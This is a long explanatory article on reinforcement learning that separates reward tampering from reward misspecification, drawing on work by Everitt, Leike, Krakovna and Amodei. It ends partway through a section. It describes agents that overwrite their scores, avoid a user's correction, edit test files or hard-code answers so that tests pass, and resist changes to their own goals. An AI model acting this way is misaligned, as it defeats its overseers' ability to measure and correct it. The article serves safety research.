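# Reward Tampering and Reward Misspecification: Why Preventing Tampering Does Not Give an Agent a Good Reward

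## What is the difference between tampering with a reward and being given the wrong one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after it acts, such as a point for hitting a target or a penalty for a collision. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build systems that play Go and poker better than any human, and developers of language models use it to teach their models mathematics and programming. It works well as long as high reward coincides with the outcome the designer wants.

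There are two ways a program can earn high reward without achieving its designer's goal. In reward misspecification, the designer's rule for awarding reward fails to capture the goal. In reward tampering, the program interferes with the equipment that produces the reward, for instance by overwriting a stored score. The reward rises in both cases, and its graph during training may look much the same, but the causes differ, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

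### How reinforcement learning works

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the formal problem in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A run therefore produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards: S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. In the simplest case, the agent's objective is the expected value of the sum R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … up to the last step. The objective is an expected value because the environment may involve chance.

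One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. Suppose that a search on a low battery yields one can seven times in ten and drains the battery the other three. The average reward for that step is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which is worse than the zero it gets for recharging. If the rescue penalty were only 0.5, the average would be +0.55, and searching would be better than recharging on that step alone. The penalty is the only part of the system that represents how undesirable a rescue is, so the designer has to express that through its size.

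This way of setting a goal has two requirements. First, the rewards must express what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto would reward a chess program only for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture pieces while losing the game. Second, the agent must be unable to rewrite the reward. It may know a great deal about how the environment computes its reward, but the computation must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" because the computation defines the task. A chess program on an isolated computer easily meets both requirements, but an agent that works in an office, on the internet or with human supervisors may meet neither.

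### Intended, implemented and observed reward

The word "reward" covers several things that normally agree but differ when something goes wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives them separate names. The intended reward is the number that would correctly express how well a situation serves the designer's purpose. Usually nobody has written it down in full. The implemented reward function is the rule that actually exists, as code or a trained model. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent, and it is what a standard agent maximises.

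The reward process includes everything that produces the observed reward, which can involve many parts. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a platform for training agents on ordinary games and websites, including Flash games that run in a web browser. A Flash game's own code awards points, stores the running score and draws it on the screen. Each game stored its score differently, so the engineers could not just read it from memory. Instead, a neural network read the digits from an image of the screen, and a network connection carried the result to the agent as its reward. The scoring rules in the game's code are the core of the implemented reward function, the running score is a stored value, and the digit reader is a sensor. A fault or an intrusion at any of these points changes what the agent receives.

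Most tasks outside games have no score that can serve as a reward. One option is to learn the reward from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out this approach as a research programme. A user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a second system called a reward model learns from this feedback what the user wants, and the agent trains on the rewards the model produces. The reward process then also includes the people, their judgements and the data that record them. The paper lists the components an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations on which the model bases its reward, the code that implements the model, and the machine register that holds the resulting number.

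A reward model can also be wrong when nobody has interfered with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. Every component runs as built, but the model has learned a rule that differs from what its users want.

With these terms, the total error in a reward splits into two parts:

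observed − intended = (observed − implemented) + (implemented − intended)

The implemented reward is the number that the reward function, as the designer installed it, would assign to the true situation. Its difference from the intended reward measures misspecification, and its difference from the observed reward measures corruption of the reward process. Corruption can be accidental, such as when a lens is dirty or a digit is misread. It counts as tampering when the agent causes it by influencing the process inappropriately.

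### One boat race, two failures

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the agent's reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

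The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

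The reward process worked throughout. The game counted real hits on real targets, and the agent received that count as its reward. But the implemented reward function did not match the intended reward. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, and the implemented function rewarded it for hitting targets.

An agent in the same game might instead be able to overwrite the stored score. It could leave its boat at the starting line and enter any number it liked. The scoring rule would still award points only for hitting targets, and the boat would have hit none, so the mismatch here is between the implemented reward function and the observed reward. A better scoring rule would not help, because even if the game awarded points only for winning the race, the agent could enter the points for a win just as easily. The agent could also use input tampering, which leaves the scoring rule unchanged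 but gives it false information, for instance through a bug that registers hits on targets the boat never touched.

The score-writing agent is hypothetical, but some games do have flaws that could make one possible. In Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves, so in theory an agent could program a higher score for itself. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived and thought that much would depend on how carefully engineers followed good software practice.

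Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path, as CoastRunners did, is a sensible way to encourage following the path, unless the items reappear, in which case the same rule rewards staying put. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising episodes from machine learning, suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. Whether a reward function is misspecified therefore depends on the environment as well as the rule, and a designer who inspects only the rule can miss the problem.

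Designers often have good reason to use a proxy reward, a stand-in for a reward they cannot use directly. NetHack is a dungeon game that a player wins by retrieving an amulet from the depths and returning to the surface. The textbook advice for chess is to reward only the win, but agents win NetHack so rarely that this would give them nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train them on the game score instead, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

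A designer can specify the wrong reward even when the goal is simple and easy to reach. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. In hindsight, the reward should obviously also have required the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the top of the blue one.

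### The four combinations

Either link can fail while the other holds, which gives four combinations.

| | Reward process intact | Reward process corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward right** | A chess program earns reward only for winning, and plays to win. | A self-driving car earns reward for arriving, and uses a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. |
| **Reward wrong** | The CoastRunners boat earns reward for hitting targets, and circles a lagoon. | An agent in a grid earns reward for rocks when the designer wants diamonds, and changes the rule so that both pay. |

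When both links hold, an agent's inventiveness is useful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and the move helped it win.

Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving at its destination. The car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it register as being there without making the trip, so it stops driving. Rewarding arrival is appropriate, but the car fails because the position that enters the reward function is false.

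Both errors occur at once in the grid example, which comes from the same paper. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The implemented function multiplies each count by a weight of +1 or −1, but the weights start out reversed, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the weights. Two other squares each flip one of the weights when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both weights to +1, avoids the user, and collects both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too, since the designer was relying on the correction.

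Suppose two rocks and one diamond end up in the goal area. The agent observes a reward of 3. The function as first installed would have given 2 − 1 = 1, and the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Tampering accounts for 2 of the total error of 4, and the wrong initial weights account for the other 2.

Some real cases are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about where the border runs. In one such case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human evaluators believed it was grasping the object. The distinction still matters in practice because the two problems call for different fixes. Leike and colleagues expect that a more accurate reward model can, at least in principle, correct a misspecified reward, whereas tampering might require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. Everitt and colleagues instead design agents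 that gain nothing by tampering, but acknowledge that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

Removing an agent's reason to tamper protects the link between the implemented reward function and the observed reward. It does not bring the implemented reward function closer to the intended reward, so an agent that never tampers can still pursue the wrong goal.

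## Are these two problems or one?

Researchers agree on most examples of unintended reward but disagree about how to group them. Some treat tampering as one kind of misspecification, and others treat the two as separate problems.

### How researchers have grouped the failures

Tampering is also known by an older name, wireheading, which comes from experiments by Olds and Milner (1954) on rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats soon became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep. By analogy, an AI system wireheads when it drives up its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal should reward.

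Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a wider category, perverse instantiation. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Perverse instantiation* defines this as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. A reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make someone smile. The system may know what its programmers meant and still pursue only the smile. Similarly, a system whose goal is to maximise a reward signal can achieve it by manipulating the signal. On this account, wireheading results from choosing the wrong goal, so reward tampering and reward misspecification are one problem.

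*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls both problems reward hacking. It classes reward hacking as a failure caused by specifying the wrong objective, one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward when it sees no messes, it might disable its vision, cover the messes, or hide from people who could point out new ones.

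"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six sources of reward hacking. One is a measure that tracks the task only until the agent optimises it strongly. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Another is that a physical device has to compute the reward, so a sufficiently capable agent could alter the device. The paper uses the word "wireheading" only for this second source, which it describes as particularly hard to prevent.

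*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) groups the failures even more broadly, as reward corruption. Its examples are the CoastRunners boat, a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and an agent that misinterprets its supervisor's behaviour. The paper's model contains a true reward, an observed reward, and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. It has no separate term for the implemented reward function, so it represents a bad rule and a broken sensor the same way. This suits the paper's question of how an agent should act when it cannot trust its reward data, because the robot in the shower faces the same uncertainty whether its sensor is wet or its designer rewarded showers by mistake.

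The distinction between the two problems dates from 2018. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sorted the sources of misalignment into types and described ways to remove each. Leike and colleagues cited that report for the term reward tampering, contrasted tampering with reward gaming, and used reward hacking to cover both. They argued that the remedies might differ because a more accurate reward model can fix gaming but does not help against tampering, which bypasses or changes the model.

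Later work was inconsistent about this division. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) put tampering back under specification gaming, a larger category that also includes the difficulty of capturing a task in a reward function and wrong assumptions about the environment. Everitt and colleagues (2021) excluded gaming from their definition of tampering, but in their conclusion they call misspecification the "more general" problem, which suggests that tampering falls within it.

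| Work | Umbrella term | Where tampering belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Perverse instantiation | One way of satisfying a goal perversely |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Reward hacking | One of six sources |
| Everitt and colleagues (2017) | Reward corruption | One of four examples |
| Leike and colleagues (2018) | Reward hacking | One of two kinds |
| Krakovna and colleagues (2020) | Specification gaming | One of three challenges |
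| Everitt and colleagues (2021) | None | Separate from gaming, but less general than misspecification |

Tom Everitt co-wrote all five works from 2017 to 2021 discussed here, so they do not represent rival schools. His categories changed with the question he and his co-authors were asking.

### What makes an influence tampering?

A designer cannot find tampering by inspecting a standard decision process, because nothing in its states, actions or rewards distinguishes a reward function that the agent should leave alone from the rest of the world.

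In the grid of rocks and diamonds, for example, the state includes the two weights as well as the positions of the objects, so the observed reward is an ordinary function of the state. Stepping on a square that flips a weight changes the state, just as pushing a rock does. The same grid could be a puzzle game in which players are supposed to flip two switches to make their tokens valuable before collecting them. The states, moves and rewards would be identical, and an agent that set both weights to +1 would be playing well.

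Everitt and colleagues (2021) therefore add two pieces of information. The first is an interpretation, which picks out part of the state as the implemented reward function. The second is a set of conditions, formally a subset of all possible state-action pairs, under which the user hopes the implemented function will eventually match the intended one. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

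In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the squares that flip the weights. A simple ban on changing the weights would be the wrong rule, because it would forbid the user's legitimate correction and allow the agent to avoid that correction.

A designer may hold these conditions without stating them, so two people could agree about everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it tampered.

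### Why input tampering is also a kind of gaming

Input tampering raises a further difficulty. In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to that view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures onto its camera lens. The fake diamonds make the count wrong even though the code that counts them hasn't changed.

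They define input tampering as changing the relationship between the reward function's input and the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. Some change is acceptable, since an agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows. The definition refers to task features because a definition based on the full state of the world would miss some tampering. If an agent holds a picture of diamonds up to the camera, the camera accurately shows a picture. The image's relationship to the full state is unchanged, but its relationship to the number of diamonds is different.

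They also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the agent gets its reward by feeding false input to a reward function it has not modified. Where one draws the boundary of the reward function determines whether the fault lies in the rule or in its input, but it doesn't change what the agent does or the reward it observes. Suppose the goal area holds one real diamond and the image shows three, so the agent observes a reward of 3 when the intended reward is 1. If the implemented function is a rule about real diamonds, it would give 1, and the error of 2 comes entirely from the false input. If it is a rule about images, it gives 3, and the error comes entirely from the rule, which rewards images of diamonds instead of real ones.

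Gaming does not always involve a false input, since the CoastRunners boat really did hit its targets.

### Hard cases

A robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, which made human evaluators believe it was grasping the object. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate human feedback, which produces a misspecified reward model, and they do not count it as tampering. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, likewise list it under reward hacking and treat wireheading separately. But the evaluators were applying the right rule, that grasping is good, to a misleading image, so the hand fooled them in roughly the way a picture taped to the lens fools a diamond counter.

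Formal definitions also conflict on this case. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world. The position of the hand is part of that state and the camera shows it accurately, so by this test hovering is task-focused and cannot be wireheading. The 2021 definition instead concerns the relationship between the image and the task, here whether the hand is holding the object. Hovering breaks that relationship, so it could count as input tampering.

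The classification may also change during training. At first the hand earns approval by misleading people. Once a reward model has learned from their mistaken judgements, it rewards hovering whether or not anyone is watching, and the problem has become ordinary reward misspecification. A second camera angle during data collection would have helped at both stages.

Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences about where to go. It can earn high reward by giving useful directions or by nudging users to choose destinations that are easier to reach, and the researchers see no clear distinction between the two. They discuss the case as tampering because the objective is stored in the users' preferences, which nudging changes.

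Engineers can lock a file, but they can't stop a system that has to communicate with a user from influencing that user's preferences. Good service also changes preferences. If the system warns that the coast road has flooded, some people will go elsewhere and be glad of the warning. If it lists the nearest restaurant first every evening, that may also change where people go, without their noticing. Calling either of these tampering requires deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, which is as much an ethical question as an engineering one.

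Some people hypothesise that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". Everitt and colleagues (2021) would count this as tampering by present-day systems if the hypothesis is true and the algorithm's intended task is to serve useful content. If the company only wanted more likes, the algorithm would be doing its intended task, so its behaviour would not count as tampering.

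Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns reward when the program passes a set of tests. If the training system computes the reward by running a test file that the agent can edit, the agent can tamper with the reward by changing the file so that every test passes. This counts as tampering because the file is part of the implemented reward function. The agent could instead game the reward by leaving the file alone and writing a program that returns only the particular answers the tests check. In that case, the tests work as built but are too weak.

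Whether an edit to the tests is reward tampering depends on the set-up. If the training system runs a hidden copy of the tests, changing the visible file does not raise the agent's reward. If the user has asked for a change in what the program does, some old tests will be out of date, and updating them is part of the job. The two problems also need different fixes. Write protection stops an agent from editing the tests, but only better tests will catch a program that memorises the answers.

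Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tries to distinguish wireheading from other failures by scale. He imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. It wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure the goal and no longer does. Building a small pressurised dome around every barometer therefore counts as wireheading. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster but not clearly wireheading, because the AI would have changed the whole atmosphere and not just the instruments. The two cases lie on a continuum, since the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet. A commenter on the post replies that no reasonably simple goal would lead an optimising agent to build medium-sized domes, so the ambiguous intermediate cases may be rare in practice.

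On this account, how close the standard example of misspecification comes to wireheading depends on the game. Armstrong thinks the CoastRunners boat was probably not wireheading, because going round and hitting targets is most of what the game offers. The same trick would be closer to wireheading in a city-building game, because the score there is supposed to reflect many different activities.

### The case for one problem

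Tampering is hard to separate from misspecification, perhaps because it is just misspecification in a reward that covers too little of the world. A designer who rewards a robot for seeing a clean floor has assumed that the robot will leave its camera uncovered. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification, which holds only inside a sealed simulator. They also describe similar failures caused by other wrong assumptions. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited an error in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. On this view, the designer should expand the specification to cover the camera, the code and the evaluators.

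An argument by Leike and colleagues shows that one reward function could, in principle, address both problems. If there are any possible histories of actions and observations in which the agent behaves as its user wants, one can define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps only if its history so far is one of them. An agent that maximises this reward will behave well. A robot that covered its camera would stop receiving reward, and the reward function would need no separate theory of tampering.

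Everitt and colleagues (2021) prove something similar for input tampering. If some deterministic policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) reliably performs the task, then a reward based on the agent's full history can remove the problem. They admit that the simplest such reward is of little use, because it rewards only following that policy, which would be easier to program directly.

The proof does not extend to tampering with the reward function. A reward function can penalise an agent that covers its camera because the function is still running afterwards. If the agent replaces the function, the original can no longer penalise anything. Amodei and colleagues likewise observe that any real implementation of an objective is imperfect, because some sequences of actions end with the agent physically replacing it. Enlarging the specification therefore deals with false inputs, at least in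 theory, but leaves the agent free to replace the reward function or overwrite its output. To prevent that, a designer has to restrict what the agent can reach or change how it evaluates its plans.

### The case for two problems

The strongest evidence that these are two problems is that a remedy for one can make the other worse. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned to play Atari games using a reward model that the researchers had trained and then frozen. As training went on, the model's predicted reward rose while the real game score plummeted. As a remedy, they discuss collecting feedback throughout the agent's training so that people can spot a loophole and correct it.

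However, the agent may be able to influence continuing feedback. As a possible defence against an agent that affects its own reward function, Amodei and colleagues suggest training the function in advance and keeping it fixed. They note that this prevents further learning and may create other weaknesses. A designer who has diagnosed only "reward hacking" therefore does not know whether to freeze the reward model or keep updating it.

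Some remedies appear to address both problems. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, which could be different physical implementations of one function or different proxies for one informal aim. These two approaches protect against different problems. Three implementations help if the agent has tampered with one of them, but if the function is wrong, all three will give the same wrong value. Three different proxies can help when one of them is bad.

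Sorting problems by remedy can also merge categories. A commenter on the LessWrong post *clarifying wireheading terminology* groups several kinds of wireheading together because a single design would solve them all: an agent that judges its plans by its current model of what is valuable, not by the reward signal it expects to receive later. Another commenter, on Armstrong's post, doubts that the distinction is worth making, arguing that the cure is always a reward function that matches the real goal. The agent that overwrites its score is a counterexample, because it would do so however good the reward function was.

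Treating these as two problems is more useful in practice, even though nobody has found a sharp boundary between them. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a correct rule, installed in the same place, would have prevented the behaviour. It would have for the circling boat, but not for an agent that can overwrite its score. For the taped pictures, the answer depends on the rule's input. A rule that receives only the latest image will fail, but one that receives the agent's whole history could in principle detect the taping.

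### What "reward hacking" means now

Recent writers disagree about the meaning of "reward hacking", the most common term for these problems. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use it for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance on the true one. Their definition compares two reward functions and does not mention the equipment that delivers the reward, so it fits misspecification much better than tampering.

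Africa and Ting define reward hacking as exploiting a reward function that correctly measures what it was designed to measure but captures the goal poorly. They define wireheading as interfering with how a system computes or observes the reward. They call wireheading a subset of reward hacking, but taken literally, the definitions exclude each other, since reward hacking requires the measurement to work and wireheading requires the agent to disrupt it. They also say that the two need fundamentally different solutions. Reward hacking calls for better reward specification, and wireheading calls for systems in which agents cannot gain control of their own reward signals.

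Africa and Ting's experiment would be hard to classify under any of these schemes. Language models answered a question, graded their own answers, and in one condition received the grade as their reward. On a summarising task, the grades rose to about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Africa and Ting call this wireheading because the model controls the measurement. One could equally call it misspecification, because the experimenters' rule was to reward the model with whatever grade it wrote down, and the rule worked as designed. The obvious fix, taking the reward from another source, both corrects the rule and removes the model's control over the reward.

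In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used "reward hacking" for cheating by language models that have finished training. For example, a model asked to fix a program may write code that passes the tests without fixing anything. The model receives no reward for this, so the behaviour is neither reward gaming nor reward tampering in the sense that applies during training. The model may have learned to cheat because a misspecified reward encouraged it, but there are other possible explanations. It may, for instance, have learned persistence from well-designed tasks and carried it too far. In that case, repairing the training rewards would not remove the cheating. Conversely, a training reward sometimes teaches a model to flatter its users, even though the model never cheats on a task.

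## How can an agent be designed so that it gains nothing by tampering?

An engineer can try to put the reward process out of an agent's reach, such as by isolating the computer that calculates the reward or by encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) do not expect such barriers to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They propose removing the agent's reason to tamper instead.

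An agent's reason to tamper is an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent pursues because it leads to more of what the agent maximises. An agent that maximises observed reward has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase that reward. A barrier removes the agent's ability to tamper, whereas the designs that Everitt and colleagues analyse leave that ability in place but stop tampering from increasing the quantity the agent maximises.

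### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues find those links by drawing the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's actions, diamond utility nodes for the rewards it maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means one node may causally influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it makes that decision.

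In the diagram for the can-collecting robot, for example, a dotted arrow runs from the first state, S₁, to the first action, A₁, because the robot can check its battery before it acts. Solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to the next state, S₂, and from S₂ to the reward, R₂. The same pattern then leads to S₃ and R₃. The probabilities are kept outside the diagram, in a table for each node. These tables would include the seven-in-ten chance that a search on a low battery yields a can.

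A directed path is a route that follows every arrow forwards. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts A → B → C, which is a directed path, with A ← B → C, which is not. In the second, B influences both A and C, so changing A does not affect C.

An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The robot has no reason to try to change the weather, because no path leads from its actions to the weather. It also has no reason to repaint itself if no path leads from its colour to its reward.

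If there is no path, the agent has no instrumental goal, but a path does not prove that it has one. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, and its probabilities may be the same whatever value the other takes. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though a path still leads from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward.

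If every path from a node to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to learn more from it. For example, wiping the windscreen helps a driver only by improving the driver's next decisions.

*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to a design in which the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, ignoring later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas the MONA agent may have an incentive to control only the state its action produces and the reward and approval it receives for that action. This rules out tampering that takes several steps to raise reward, but not tampering that raises it immediately.

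All these conclusions depend on whether the designer drew the right arrows in the diagram. If the real system contains a connection missing from the diagram, the agent may have an instrumental goal that the diagram appears to rule out.

### Why a standard agent changes its reward function

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent's reward at each step is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

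Each Θ is one of the grid's two weights, and the subscript t shows that it can change over time. The weights start out reversed, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and either the user or the agent can change them.

In the diagram for this grid, the weights at each step have their own node, written Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on. The designer wants the agent to earn reward by moving objects around, which is the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the diagram also contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, because the agent's first action can change the weights that determine its next reward.

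Here the path does correspond to a real incentive, because a standard agent gets the most observed reward by setting both weights to +1 and avoiding the user. The agent may not need to understand why this works, since it could find the strategy by trial and error.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the problem also arises outside the grid. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can type a certain command instead of a move to replace its utility function, which here acts as the reward function, with one that gives 1 in every situation.

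Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. After the replacement, the agent receives this maximum whatever happens on the board. They prove that such a replacement is always optimal for an agent that evaluates each future situation with the utility function it will have at that time.

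### Evaluating the future with the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, according to Everitt and colleagues (2021). He was designing the Gödel machine (2007), a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. He solved the problem by having the program evaluate predicted futures with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey (2011) and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) also discussed this method, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation.

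Suppose the present step is k and the last step is m. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over t = k+1, …, m

and a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

The only difference is that Θ_t has become Θ_k. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be installed at that time, while the current-reward-function agent scores all of them with the one installed now. Its next action cannot change Θ_k, which was in place before the agent chose the action.

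In the grid, the agent can still predict that flipping the diamond weight would increase its observed reward. But it scores the resulting states with the current weights, which count a diamond in the goal area as −1, so flipping the weight no longer makes collecting diamonds attractive.

However, the agent repeats this calculation at every step. If the weights have changed, it uses the new ones and may undo its earlier work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area, encounter the user, and then remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent and distinguish agents that plan for it from agents that don't.

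A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account that changing its reward function would change its later actions. The relevant path is A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the agent scores R₃ with its original function. By preserving that function, the agent ensures that its later actions serve its present aim. This formalizes an argument by Stephen Omohundro (2008), who held that AI systems will try to protect their goals because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. In the grid, the agent leaves the weight squares alone and gathers rocks. It also avoids the user, whose correction would stop it from collecting them.

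A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function, even if that function is about to change. The idea comes from Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which used objectives that ignore the effect of an interruption on later behaviour. The TI-ignoring agent's plan has no path from a future reward function to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to change the function or to protect it. In the grid, it sets out to collect rocks and does not go around the user. The user corrects the weights, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended.

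This success depends partly on the layout. The agent has no reason to seek out the user either, so if the user stood in a distant corner, it would keep collecting rocks. Because the agent is indifferent to the weights, it also would not make a detour to avoid a weight square on its shortest route.

The calculations also differ. A TI-considering agent has to work backwards to plan for changes to its reward function. It finds the best last action for every reward function it might have by then, uses those results to choose the action before, and continues back to the present. A TI-ignoring agent only has to predict future states and score them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which values each action on the assumption that the best available actions will follow, may be naturally TI-ignoring. They suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns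 from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering.

### Protecting the reward function or accepting corrections

The 2016 paper analysed three similar agents under different names.

| 2016 name | Corresponds to | Evaluates the future with | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Standard agent | Its future utility function | Encourages it | An agent that cares only about surviving |
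| Realistic | TI-considering agent | Its present utility function | Discourages it | Resisting modification |
| Ignorant | TI-ignoring agent | Its present utility function | Indifferent | Damaging itself |

Everitt and colleagues (2016) preferred the realistic agent. They proved that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function. Hibbard (2011) had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* that at least one optimal policy does not change the utility function. Everitt and colleagues' stronger result matters because an agent may follow any of its optimal policies, so a designer needs all of them to be safe.

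By contrast, they saw the ignorant agent's indifference as a fault, because an agent that does not foresee the effects of changing itself might damage its own circuits. The 2021 paper treats this indifference as a possible advantage, because it lets a user correct a mistake.

The two judgements start from different assumptions about the reward. The 2016 paper measures performance by the initial utility function and assumes it captures what the designer wants, so any change is a risk. In the 2021 grid, the initial weights are wrong, so the agent that protects them keeps collecting rocks. A designer therefore has to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it.

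Protecting the initial function can cause other problems. The 2016 paper notes that a realistic agent meant to improve its utility function by learning has reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a feature that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because exploration usually lowers expected utility by its current estimate, even though exploration may be needed to correct a mistaken picture of the world.

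Everitt and colleagues (2021) also discuss agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. These agents either learn the intended reward directly or use the reward function that would have resulted if they had followed a fixed, safe policy.

### Three assumptions behind the guarantees

A TI-considering agent's only instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it, if the function is private, uninformative and state-based. Each condition requires certain arrows to be missing from the diagram.

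A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions, so a function that others can read is not private. Suppose two programs can inspect each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One might rewrite its reward function to influence the other's decision by showing that it can be trusted, even if it evaluates the result entirely by its old function.

A reward function is uninformative if it gives the agent no clues about how the world will behave. If a user's reaction to a changed reward function would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent might change the function just to see the reaction. TI-ignoring agents don't need the assumption that reward functions are uninformative, because they plan as though they will not observe their future reward functions.

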